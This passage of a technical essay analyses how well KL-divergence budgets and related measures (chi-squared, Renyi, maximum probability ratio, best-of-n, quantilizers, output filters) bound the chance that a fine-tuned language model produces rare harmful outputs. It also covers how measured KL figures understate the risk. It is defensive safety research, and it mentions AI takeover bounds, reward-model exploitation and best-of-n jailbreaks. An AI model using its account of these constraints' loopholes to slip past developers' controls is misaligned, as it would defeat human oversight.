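Because of the logarithm in the denominator, a rarer event has a lower maximum probability, but not by much. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the general rate while comparing ways of limiting how far a policy may move in one update. His Lemma 4.6 considers a single decision with one rare action of probability p and any number of common actions that share the rest equally. If the KL budget stays fixed as p shrinks, the largest probability the updated policy can give the rare action falls in proportion to 1/ln(1/p), regardless of the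 number of common actions.

The proof first merges the common actions into a single outcome, which leaves the two-outcome divergence. As p shrinks to zero, q must too, because otherwise q ln(q/p) would grow without limit and exceed the budget. The term q ln(1/p) then outweighs the rest of the divergence, so q is at most ε/ln(1/p) times a factor that approaches 1 as the action gets rarer.

That factor is why the bare ratio is not a bound for any particular p, and it approaches 1 very slowly. At 0.01 nats it is 1.65 for an event of one in a billion, and still 1.05 for an event of probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. (The lemma also covers a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, under which the maximum falls much faster.)

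The exact maxima at a budget of 0.01 nats show what the rate means in practice:

| Probability p under the reference model | Exact maximum of q | Multiple of p |
|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0.82% | 8 |
| one in a million | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| one in a billion | 0.079% | 790,000 |
| one in a trillion | 0.052% | 520 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.031% | 310 trillion |

Between the first and last rows, the event becomes a million billion times rarer, but its maximum probability falls only by a factor of 26. At a budget of 1 nat, reducing the event's probability under the reference model from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ lowers the maximum only from 5.9 to 2.7 per cent. Developers who make a harm a thousand times rarer in the reference model therefore do very little to lower the maximum probability that the KL budget allows.

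The bound's slow growth with p also has two advantages, which answer much of the case for additive bounds. The first is that nobody needs to know p exactly. Since the maximum rises with p, a rough upper limit on p is enough. If testers draw three million outputs from the reference model and find no harmful ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that p is at most one in a million. The maximum is then 0.16 per cent, only twice what it would be if they could establish a limit of one in a billion. Even with 3,000 clean outputs, the maximum is 0.82 per cent, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow slightly over 7 per cent.

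The other advantage is that a single KL limit covers all harms together. Suppose there are twelve separate kinds of harmful output, each with a probability of one in a billion. Any one of them could rise to 0.079 per cent, but they could not all do so at once. Together they form a single event with a probability of twelve in a billion, which could rise to at most 0.097 per cent.

The protection is complete only at p = 0, and the maximum falls very slowly as p approaches zero. At 0.01 nats, p would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ for the maximum to fall to one in a million. One particular long text can be that improbable under a language model, but a whole class of harmful outputs is very unlikely to be, because it includes short, plausible texts.

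Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a reference model that gives exact zeros. Their imitator keeps a set of models of the trusted person that the data make plausible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person for help. If the set contains the correct model, which they show is highly likely under suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. It then gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so any finite KL budget relative to the imitator would rule those actions out. Any such budget is also at least as strict as the same budget relative to the person. But the imitator is intractable to compute, and the paper describes approximating it for language models as an open problem.

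### How much protection that is

Under a KL budget of 0.01 nats, the highest probability an updated model can give the harmful event is about a ninetieth of Pinsker's bound. That is still nearly 800,000 times p, the event's probability under the reference model.

Whether this counts as protection depends on how often the developer can tolerate the event. If a rate of one in a thousand is acceptable, the logarithm helps a great deal. Pinsker's inequality can certify that rate only for budgets up to 0.000002 nats, while the exact calculation allows 0.0128, more than 6,000 times as much. A model may be able to learn something within the larger budget but not within the smaller one.

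A probability of one in a thousand is still too high for a catastrophe. The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* addresses this case. It proposes running a powerful model of unknown safety beside a weaker one that is known to be harmless, and blending their output probabilities so that the blend's KL divergence from the harmless model stays below a limit. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to the distribution of the outputs' consequences, provided the world responds to a given output in the same way whichever model wrote it. The event A can therefore be something that happens in the world, such as a successful takeover by the AI, as well as a set of texts.

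The post's author set out to recommend KL but found that the probability of catastrophe grows linearly with the KL allowed and shrinks only slowly as the harmless model's own probability of catastrophe falls. The author calls the resulting bounds "very weak" and concludes that security measures adequate for the weaker model may not hold against the stronger one. A reader objects more bluntly in a comment that if the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, the penalty for stabbing is only the logarithm of a trillion. That is 27.6 nats, and a budget of 0.01 nats allows a stabbing probability of up to 0.052 per cent.

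The objection can be made exact by asking what budget would hold the event to k times its original probability. For every k above 1,

d(kp‖p) ≥ p (k ln k − k + 1),

and for rare events the two sides are almost equal. Any ε below the right-hand side therefore guarantees a rise of less than k-fold. For k = 2 the bracket is 0.386, which gives the 3.9×10⁻¹⁰ nats for a doubling. The bracket grows only slightly faster than k itself, so the budget has to stay tiny until k is very large.

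A small budget also limits what the model can learn. Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for behaviour that occurs about half the time, so it gives a fair idea of how far a benchmark score could move on the prompts that the budget covers:

| Largest acceptable rise in an event of one in a billion | KL budget that guarantees it (nats) | Largest change in a common behaviour (percentage points) |
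|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.9×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0014 |
| 10-fold | 1.4×10⁻⁸ | 0.008 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.9×10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.0128 | 8.0 |

To keep the rare event from becoming more than a thousand times more likely, a developer cannot let any score on those prompts move by more than 0.17 points. Few developers would train a model for such a small change. In the last row, scores can move enough to be useful, but the rare event can also become a million times more likely.

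The improvement from the safety training that Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B required a KL divergence of at least 0.013 nats on the test prompts. That is also enough to raise the probability of a different harm from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This does not mean that their training did so, but a KL budget large enough to permit the improvement could not have ruled it out.

As the KL budget ε shrinks, the maximum probability of a rare event falls nearly in proportion to ε, while the largest possible change in common behaviour falls only with its square root. A developer who can accept small improvements can therefore use a very small budget to reduce the risk by a larger factor than the usefulness. At 0.0001 nats, a score near 50 per cent can still move by 0.7 points. The probability of an event that was originally one in a billion cannot exceed 0.0012 per cent, although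 that limit is still 12,000 times the original probability.

On these figures, Cohen and colleagues are half right that very unlikely outcomes remain very unlikely. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 10 per cent does require a high KL divergence, about 1.7 nats, and raising it to an even chance requires about 9.7. With a budget of 0.01 nats the event stays below one in a thousand, which many people would call very unlikely, though they might not if it involved a power station or an AI system with a billion users. At the paper's own budgets the claim fails for such an event, since 10 nats allow a probability slightly above one half. To keep an event below 1 per cent with a budget of 10 nats, the reference model would have to give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

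## Limiting the probability ratio instead of KL

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a small share of outputs adds little to it. A KL limit of 0.01 nats therefore allows a one-in-a-billion event to become about 795,000 times more likely. Some researchers conclude that KL is the wrong quantity to limit. Developers who fear that some output will become vastly more likely than before can limit the ratio new(y)/ref(y) itself.

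### Three measures that charge more for a large ratio

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio where KL averages its logarithm:

χ² = (average of new(y)/ref(y) under the updated model) − 1.

It also equals the sum of (new(y) − ref(y))²/ref(y) over all outputs. Like KL, it cannot grow when someone sorts the outputs into just A and not A. For those two groups the sum is

(q−p)²/p + (q−p)²/(1−p) = (q−p)² / ( p(1−p) ),

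which gives

q ≤ p + √( χ² p(1−p) ).

As in Pinsker's inequality, the gap is at most the square root of a quantity proportional to the budget. But here p also appears under the root, so the bound shrinks as the event gets rarer.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, averages a power of the ratio:

D_α = ln( average of (new(y)/ref(y))^(α−1) under the updated model ) / (α−1).

A higher α gives more weight to large ratios, and D_α never falls as α rises. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). For the bound, sort the outputs into A and not A again. The average is then at least q(q/p)^(α−1), the contribution of A alone, so e^((α−1)D_α) ≥ q^α p^(1−α). Solving for q gives

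q ≤ ( p e^(D_α) )^((α−1)/α).

The exponent is 1/2 at α = 2 and 0.9 at α = 10. It approaches 1 as α grows without limit, and D_α then approaches the maximum divergence D_∞, the logarithm of the largest ratio that any output has. If no single output has become more than e^(D_∞) times as likely, no set of outputs has either:

q ≤ e^(D_∞) p.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derived the Rényi bound for people who calculate the chance of a rare failure, such as an overflowing data buffer, from a model that may be slightly wrong. They choose whichever α gives the lowest limit for the event in question. Letting α go to infinity gives the maximum-ratio bound, which they call "much cruder" because it uses nothing about the ratios except the largest. Even with the best α, their bound becomes trivial once the KL divergence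 exceeds ln(1/p). For an event of one in a billion that is 20.7 nats, the same threshold at which a model can produce the event every time. (They define the Rényi divergence with an extra factor of 1/α, so a value from their paper has to be multiplied by α before it fits the formula above.)

### What a budget of 0.01 means in each measure

The worst-case model from the running example has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, a chi-squared divergence of about 630 and a maximum divergence of 13.6 nats. A cap of 0.01 on either of the last two would rule it out easily, but would also rule out many updates that a KL cap of 0.01 allows:

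| Measure capped at 0.01 | Largest q for an event of one in a billion (billionths) | Largest rise in a behaviour that starts at 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 790,000 | 7.1 |
| Chi-squared | 3,200 | 5.0 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Maximum divergence | 1.01 | 0.5 |

Part of the stricter measures' advantage in the middle column therefore comes from allowing less change of any kind. Most of the advantage remains in a fairer test, which gives each measure the smallest limit that still lets a behaviour's probability rise from 50 to 55 per cent. Those limits are 0.005 nats of KL, a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 and a largest ratio of 1.1. The probability of the one-in-a-billion event can then reach 420,000 in a billion under the KL limit, 3,200 in a billion under the chi-squared limit and 1.1 in a billion under the ratio limit.

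A KL limit and a ratio cap differ most when a developer wants to guarantee that no event more than doubles in probability. For an event with probability one in a billion, the KL budget has to be 3.9×10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the probability of common behaviour can change by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. A ratio cap of 2 gives the same guarantee for every event but still lets a behaviour rise from 50 to 100 per cent.

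### The same policy under every measure

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is a good test case because all the measures can be compared on the same policy. Here n = 1000, and the score is continuous, so there are no ties.

The largest ratio follows from an exact formula in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. This is at most n(F − G), and F − G is the reference model's probability of y, so no output becomes more than n times as likely. For a harmful event, a shorter argument is that the developer can keep a harmful output only if at least one of the 1000 draws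 was harmful, which has probability at most 1000p.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives formulas for the other measures. The KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, the chi-squared divergence is (n−1)²/(2n−1), and the Rényi divergence of order α is ln( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ) / (α−1). For p = 10⁻⁹ they lead to these limits:

| Measure and bound | Value for best-of-1000 | Limit on q |
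|---|---|---|
| KL, Pinsker's inequality | 5.91 nats | above 100% |
| KL, exact maximum | 5.91 nats | 32% |
| Chi-squared | 499 | 0.07% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.65 nats | 0.0003% |
| Maximum divergence | 6.91 nats | 0.0001% |

The policy can come very close to the last limit. If the reward model scores harmful outputs above all others, the policy produces one with probability just under one in a million. A developer who knew only the KL divergence would have to allow for a rate more than 300,000 times higher.

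Best-of-1000 is also far from the reference model by ordinary measures. By Mroueh's formula, its total variation distance is 0.992, so an observer who could see the scores would identify the source of a single output 99.6 per cent of the time. It beats a fresh draw from the reference model on score 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet the rare event becomes at most a thousand times more likely. By contrast, the worst-case model at 0.01 nats is nearly impossible to tell from the reference model but far more likely to produce the event.

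Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound for language models, whose outputs are discrete. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when no output is very probable. For n = 1000, its error stays below 0.01 nats if every output has a probability of at most about five in a billion, which is realistic for long answers but not for one-word ones. The 32 per cent limit remains valid when the formula overestimates KL, and the limit on the ratio does not depend on the formula.

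A thousandfold limit protects only against events that start out very rare. If p is one in a thousand and harmful outputs score highest, best-of-1000 produces a harmful output 63 per cent of the time. Attackers exploit this, and Beirami and colleagues cite two studies that use best-of-n to break models' safety training.

### How much a rarer event gains

Under a KL cap, making a harm rarer in the reference model hardly lowers the maximum probability a policy can give it. By contrast, Russo's lemma about a single rare action shows that under a fixed chi-squared cap, this maximum falls in proportion to √p, where p is the action's probability in the reference model. The bound above shows that the maximum cannot be higher. To show that a policy can reach this rate, Russo raises the rare action's probability by c√p and lowers the common actions' probabilities evenly to compensate. The rare action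 then adds c² to the divergence and the common actions add almost nothing, so the policy stays within the cap for any c below the cap's square root.

Reducing p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ lowers the maximum q about 32,000-fold under a chi-squared budget of 0.01, but only 2.6-fold under a KL budget of 0.01 nats.

The square root is still a weakness when relative change matters, because the multiple q/p that a chi-squared cap allows grows as p shrinks. For this reason, Dupuis and colleagues call a standard sensitivity bound "rather useless" for rare events. The bound rests on Fisher information, which measures the chi-squared divergence produced by a very small change in a model's parameters. The criticism may not matter to a developer whose target is an absolute rate. A limit of 3.2 in a million may be acceptable to them even though it is 3,200 times the original rate.

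The bound from a ratio cap depends much more strongly on p than the KL maximum does, so it requires better knowledge of p. If testing shows only that p is at most one in a million, a ratio cap of 2 guarantees only that q is at most two in a million, however small p really is. Even so, the KL maximum for the same limit on p is 0.16 per cent, about 800 times higher.

### Penalising chi-squared during training

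Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use chi-squared to address a different problem, which is that a model can exploit mistakes in a learned reward. If the updated model writes some output a thousand times as often as the reference model did, people's comparisons of the reference model's outputs contain little information about that output. They measure this lack of data by the average probability ratio under the updated model, which is 1 + χ². They argue that a KL penalty is "too weak" to stop the model from exploiting the mistakes.

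Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without such a guarantee, the number may depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could have learned.

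Suppose the estimated reward for a rare harmful output is too high by 20β, where β is the weight of the penalty, and all other outputs have equal rewards. With a KL penalty alone, the best policy multiplies the odds of the harmful output by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which raises a probability of one in a billion to 33 per cent. If the penalty also includes half the chi-squared divergence, the best policy multiplies the output's probability by z, where z + ln z = 21. This gives z of about 18, so the probability rises only to about 18 in a billion.

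In this example the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the error in the reward, whereas with KL alone it can grow exponentially. But the method still only penalizes large ratios, so an error of a million times β would produce a ratio of about a million. The theorem also concerns average reward, so it does not bound the probability of a rare harm.

### Measuring the largest ratio

A cap on the largest probability ratio is hard to verify from outside, because there are too many possible texts to check and a sample shows the ratio only for the outputs it contains.

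Suppose evaluators draw three million outputs from the updated model, compute both models' probabilities for each, and find no ratio above 2. They can then be 95 per cent confident that outputs with larger ratios make up at most one in a million of the updated model's outputs. Any harmful output either has a ratio of at most 2 or belongs to that remainder, so

q ≤ 2p + 0.000001.

The second term does not shrink with p, so for an event with probability one in a billion, the evaluators would have learned about as much by checking the same three million outputs for harm. But the ratio test doesn't need a judge or a list of harms, because calculating the ratios doesn't require interpreting the texts.

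A similar remainder appears in Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, where the harmful event is copying a protected work. They first prove the maximum-ratio bound and then look for a KL version. That version requires the logarithm of the ratio to stay close to its average except with probability δ, and it adds δ to the bound. In the worst case at 0.01 nats, the harmful outputs are among the exceptions, so the bound has to include their full probability of 0.079 per cent.

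Chi-squared is hard to estimate from a small sample, even though it is an average. The worst-case model's value of about 630 comes almost entirely from harmful outputs, which make up one in 1,260 of its outputs. Evaluators who draw 100 outputs from that model have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no harmful one, and would then estimate a divergence close to zero. For the policies he studies, Russo describes an unbiased estimator that compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every step. This removes the noise from the choice of each token, but the estimate still depends on which texts the evaluators draw.

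### Building the limit into the procedure

Developers can avoid the measurement problem by using a procedure that cannot exceed the cap. Best-of-n is one example, because the number of draws limits the probability ratio no matter how the reward model scores the outputs.

Another is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed for agents whose stated goal leaves out things their designers care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. While a maximiser takes the highest-scoring action, however strange, a quantilizer ranks actions from a reference distribution by score and picks at random from a top share, such as the top 1 per cent.

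The quantilizer makes every action in the top 1 per cent 100 times as likely and the rest impossible. The probability of a one-in-a-billion event can therefore rise to at most one in ten million. The quantilizer's KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a KL limit of that size would by itself allow the event's probability to reach 25 per cent. The expected amount of any harm, including harms that the designers never listed, can also rise at most a hundredfold. But if the reference distribution already causes serious harm fairly often, limiting the increase to a factor of 100 gives no protection.

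Fine-tuning on successful outputs would ideally also limit the probability ratio. Developers draw outputs from the reference model, keep those that pass some test, and train the model to imitate them. The ideal result is the reference distribution restricted to successes. If the reference model succeeds a quarter of the time, this policy makes no output more than four times as likely. Russo proves that this policy is also, to a first approximation, the best one within a chi-squared limit that the data determine.

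He acknowledges that imitating successes may improve an agent only slightly. In his example, an agent chooses at random between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Imitating its successes raises its overall success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is one per cent of the gain from always choosing the better option.

The limit applies to the ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates. Russo's guarantee for the trained network is Pinsker's inequality again, √(Δ/2), where Δ is the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the network, averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. Even the better bound that Lee and colleagues used for this direction of KL would allow a harmful output 1.0 per cent of the time at Δ = 0.01, however rare it was under the ideal policy. The same applies to a model trained to imitate best-of-n, as Llama 2 was according to Beirami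 and colleagues. To keep the original limit, a developer has to run the procedure itself for every output.

### Filtering outputs by their ratio

Vyas and colleagues show how to limit the probability ratio in their paper on copyright. They compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular work, and call the model k-near access-free if its divergence from the safe model is at most k bits. When divergence is measured as the log of the largest probability ratio (the maximum divergence), the model can reproduce the work at most 2^k times as often as the safe model would by accident.

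Their first algorithm splits the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. It then gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The combined model reproduces any protected work at most 1/(1 − TV) times as often as the model trained without it, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. If TV is 0.01, each original model might copy a work from its half 1 per cent of the time, but the combined model copies that work at most 1.01 times as often as the model trained without it.

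A second algorithm works with any model and can be applied directly to the running example. It draws an output y from the updated model and accepts it with probability

min( 1, K × ref(y)/new(y) ),

drawing again after each rejection. No accepted output can have a ratio above K divided by the share of draws that the filter accepts. That share is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the updated and reference models.

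At a KL budget of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance from the reference model to 0.071, so the filter accepts at least 92.9 per cent of draws. With K = 2, an event that has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model then has a probability of at most 2.2 in a billion under the filtered model. Without the filter, it could have reached 790,000 in a billion. In that worst case, the filter rejects 0.079 per cent of draws, all of them harmful. Pinsker's inequality barely limits the probability of the harmful output itself, but it does guarantee that the filter rejects few draws. To use the filter, the developer has to keep the reference model available and compute two probabilities for every output.

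In an image experiment, Vyas and colleagues added copies of two pictures to a standard training set until the copies made up about 2 per cent of it. A filter with a threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5 per cent of the outputs, and the researchers found no copies among 2,000 images that passed. This result is stronger evidence for the filter than the formal limit is, because 500 bits allow a probability ratio of about 10¹⁵⁰. The limit is informative only if the safe model almost never reproduces a picture, and the researchers estimate that probability at far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. If the safe model produced a harmful output with a probability of one in a billion, the limit would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

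### Long outputs and repeated requests

The probability ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a cap of c nats on each token's log ratio allows a log ratio of cT nats over T tokens. With a cap of 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens can become up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. After about 2,070 tokens the allowed factor reaches one billion, and the cap no longer limits the probability of an event that started at one in a billion.

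In the language experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the bound on the maximum divergence averaged 0.228 bits per token for the larger of their two model sizes. If that average held throughout a text, the upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-billion event would reach 1 after about 130 tokens. For copying, though, a longer work is also harder to reproduce by accident. Their safe models have an entropy of about 3.2 bits per token, so under what the researchers call a "crude interpretation", the chance of an accidental copy shrinks much faster than the permitted ratio grows. But there is no reason for programs that delete someone's backups to become rarer as outputs get longer, since such a program can be a few lines long.

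Best-of-n and the filter avoid this growth within one answer if they judge the answer as a whole, but not across answers. Capping the probability ratio at 2 per answer still allows a ratio of about one billion over 30 answers, which matters if the harm takes 30 steps. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright definition and still enable verbatim copying, and points out that the definition guarantees nothing against a user who sends many prompts.

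p also depends on the prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model will comply, so p is close to 1 and no multiple of it is a useful limit. Similarly, if the reference model produces harmful output for a prompt, any updated model that stays close to the reference will too.

### Useful novelty needs large ratios too

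Vyas and colleagues concede that the maximum divergence may be "too stringent" and rule out models that are arguably safe. Suppose an update raises the probability of an odd but harmless text from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The largest ratio is then 1,000, but the change adds only about six billionths of a nat to the KL divergence and a millionth to chi-squared. An order between 2 and infinity is less sensitive to single outputs but limits very rare harms less tightly.

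A harder case is a new skill that the model should use only occasionally. Suppose a coding model learns to call a new library function that suits one program in a thousand, and the reference model would have called it once in a billion. The KL divergence from this change is 0.0128 nats, slightly more than the budget in the running example. The change requires a probability ratio of one million, so a ratio cap of 1,000 would limit the function to one program in a million. The figures are the same for a harmful program whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, so no measure that uses only the two models' probabilities can distinguish the two changes.

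A developer can get past the cap in stages by making each improved model the reference for the next round of training. After two rounds with a ratio cap of 1,000, the library function and the code that deletes the backups can each appear in one program in a thousand.

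## What the measured KL figure covers

The bounds so far assume that D(new‖ref) over whole outputs is at most 0.01 nats. Under that assumption, an event with probability one in a billion under the reference model can have a probability q of at most 0.079 per cent under the new model. But a figure of "KL = 0.01" in a training log or a paper may measure a different quantity. It may be averaged over the reference model's outputs rather than the new model's, calculated per token, averaged over thousands of prompts, or measured against a recent version of the model rather than the reference. Each of these differences changes the largest q that the figure permits.

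### The other direction

Suppose the 0.01 nats limits D(ref‖new) instead. Sorting outputs into A and not A works as before, but p and q trade places:

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln( (1−p)/(1−q) ) ≤ ε.

For a tiny p the first term hardly counts. If the event rises from one in a billion to 1 per cent, that term is about −0.00000002 nats. The second term is almost exactly −ln(1−q), so to within a negligible error

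q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε),

which is 1.0 per cent at 0.01 nats. Lee and colleagues' limit on rejected responses has the same form, because their target gives those responses a probability of zero. The formula does not contain p, so the logarithm no longer protects anyone. The limit is 1.0 per cent whether the reference model produces the event once in a billion uses, once in a trillion or never.

D(ref‖new) averages over the reference model's outputs. The reference model writes the destructive program once in a billion uses, so even a ten-million-fold rise in that program's probability gets a weight of one in a billion. Nearly all of the measured divergence comes from every other output becoming 1 per cent less likely. A model at this limit has a D(new‖ref) of 0.15 nats, fifteen times the budget.

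This direction, D(ref‖new), instead penalises the new policy for dropping things the reference model did, as Russo explains. If the reference model adds a certain safety warning to 1 per cent of its answers, a limit of 0.01 nats on D(ref‖new) keeps the warning in at least 0.16 per cent of them. The new policy can drop the warning altogether with a D(new‖ref) of just over 0.01 nats.

Some widely used training methods limit D(ref‖new). Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), introduced a reinforcement learning method that caps it at every update, with the previous policy as the reference. Their theorem concerns average reward and works through total variation distance, so for their purpose the direction makes no difference. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly swaps one direction for the other "without weakening the guarantee".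 That is true of average reward. For an event of one in a billion, the exchange moves the limit between 1.0 and 0.079 per cent. (The paper itself ends up with D(new‖old), the safer choice here.)

The safety-circuit loss of Liu and colleagues also puts the reference model first, but it compares internal activations, which are not probabilities. To get a KL divergence from them, the paper either rescales the activations so that they sum to 1 or treats each as the centre of a bell curve with variance σ². In the second case the divergence for one feature is

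(new activation − old activation)² / (2σ²).

The direction of the KL no longer matters here, but the choice of σ does. Halving σ quadruples the reported KL without any change in the model. A value of 0.01 nats means that the feature has moved by 0.14σ. By the data-processing inequality, a limit on the KL between activations would also apply to outputs if both models turned those activations into text in the same way. Liu and colleagues deliberately leave the rest of the model free to change, so their KL figure sets no limit on q.

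### Tokens and whole outputs

Since the probability ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and averaging that sum gives the chain rule:

The KL divergence of the updated model from the reference model, D(new‖ref), is the sum of the KL at each token from 1 to T, averaged over the updated model's texts.

Cohen and colleagues use this rule to add up an agent's KL over its whole lifetime. At 0.01 nats per token, an output of 1,000 tokens has a KL of 10 nats, which is enough for the one-in-a-billion event to reach a probability of 51.6 per cent. To stay within 0.01 nats for the whole output, the model could average at most 0.00001 nats per token.

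A per-token average also doesn't show how the KL is distributed across tokens. Almost all of the 10 nats could come from the few tokens that determine whether the model writes a destructive program, while the model matches the reference model everywhere else.

A cap on the KL at every token would rule this out, but it could still allow a large chance of harm. Suppose the reference model can begin the destructive code at any of 1,000 tokens, with a probability of one in a trillion at each. A cap of 0.01 nats per token lets the updated model begin it with a probability of up to 0.052 per cent at each token, which gives about a 41 per cent chance that the code begins somewhere in the text.

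Published methods treat sequence length differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a penalty applied at each token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sums the log-probabilities over the sequence, which gives the figure required for the bounds. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalytic materials, divides by the sequence length and calls the result equivalent to an estimate of D(new‖ref). That result is a per-token estimate, so for a 500-token answer it is 500 times too small. This doesn't undermine the paper's aim of preserving the model's language and formatting, but a reader who used the figure to bound the probability of rare events would get a bound that is far too low.

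Latif and colleagues report enough detail to convert KL per token into KL per response. For comparison with their own method, they trained a model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. The logged KL, averaged over tokens, stayed below about 0.0019 nats. If that were the KL for a whole response, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event could rise to at most 0.017 per cent. But the responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the KL per response may have been as high as 1.4 or 1.5 nats, which would allow the event's probability to reach 8 to 9 per cent.

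The chain rule also requires that the texts come from the updated model. Russo describes a method, mirror-descent policy optimization, that compares the new policy with the old one at each step but weights the steps by how often the *old* policy reaches them. Suppose the reference model opens a program in an unusual way once in 10,000 outputs, and after that opening turns destructive once in 100,000 times. The updated model uses the opening in 0.34 per cent of its outputs and then always turns destructive. With the old policy's weights, the divergence is 0.0098 nats, which is within the budget, because the old policy so rarely produces the opening after which the two models differ most. The true D(new‖ref) is 0.048 nats, and q is more than four times the supposed maximum.

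### Estimates from a sample

Developers rarely calculate the KL divergence exactly. They estimate it from text the model has written, and Latif and colleagues warn that their logged value is not an unbiased estimate. Latif and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and at each step considered only the most likely tokens that together held 95 per cent of the probability. They then computed the log-probabilities from the unmodified model. Discarding unlikely tokens may prevent a rare harmful response from ever being sampled, in which case the logged value cannot reflect a rise in its probability.

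Even unmodified sampling can miss it, as it can with chi-squared. The estimator that Latif and colleagues used gives each sampled item the value

e^δ − δ − 1, where δ = ln( ref/new ).

The KL estimator is never negative, and with correct sampling its average is the KL divergence. But a sample of 100 whole outputs from the worst-case model is usually all harmless, and the estimator then gives about 0.0000003 nats, when the true value is 0.01. A developer would need to sample about 3,800 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful one.

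A measured KL near zero is therefore weak evidence against a change confined to rare outputs. Comparing full next-token distributions, as Russo does for chi-squared, may detect the change at the point where the destructive program first differs from an ordinary one.

### An average over prompts

A language model has a different output distribution for each prompt, and reported KL figures are usually means over many prompts. A mean of 0.01 nats can come from 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. On that prompt, the probability of the event can reach 51.6 per cent.

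The mean KL still limits the overall rate. Because KL divergence is convex, the average of q over all prompts cannot exceed 0.079 per cent if p averages one in a billion. In the example, the average of q is 0.052 per cent. A developer estimating how many incidents to expect in a billion uses can rely on the mean as long as the prompts in use resemble those in the measurement. If some prompts are up to 100 times as common in use as in the measurement, the mean KL in use could be as high as 1 nat, which permits a rate of 5.9 per cent.

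A limit on mean KL across prompts offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the prompt. Making the harmful output certain on a given prompt requires a KL of 20.7 nats there, so a model with a mean KL of 0.01 nats could produce that output every time on about one prompt in 2,070 and match the reference model exactly on all the others. An attacker who found one of those prompts would succeed at every attempt.

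Schulman and colleagues' theory avoids this problem by limiting the largest KL divergence across all the situations an agent can meet. They found this impractical because it imposes a separate constraint for every situation, so they replaced the maximum with an average, which they call a "heuristic approximation". *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* makes the same replacement "for tractability". In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the average worked about as well as the maximum, but they measured task performance, which one bad situation in a thousand would barely affect.

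Goel and colleagues also average the KL over the fine-tuning data, but they object to a fixed penalty because it restricts every example equally. Their risk-based penalty works well against common harms but is less reassuring for the coding model, whose destructive program answers an ordinary request. One of their two risk estimators scores a request before the model writes anything, so it would probably rate this request as safe, and the penalty would be weakest where the harm occurs.

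The prompt also includes any system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's request. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety instruction in the system prompt and tested without it. They point out that KL values logged with the instruction do not bound the change in the unsafe rate without it. In the extreme case, a model could have a logged KL of zero because it matches the reference model exactly whenever the instruction is present, yet produce the harmful output every time the instruction is absent.

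They explain how this can happen through the model's weights. If u is a small change in the weights, the KL divergence on the training prompts is approximately

½ uᵀFu,

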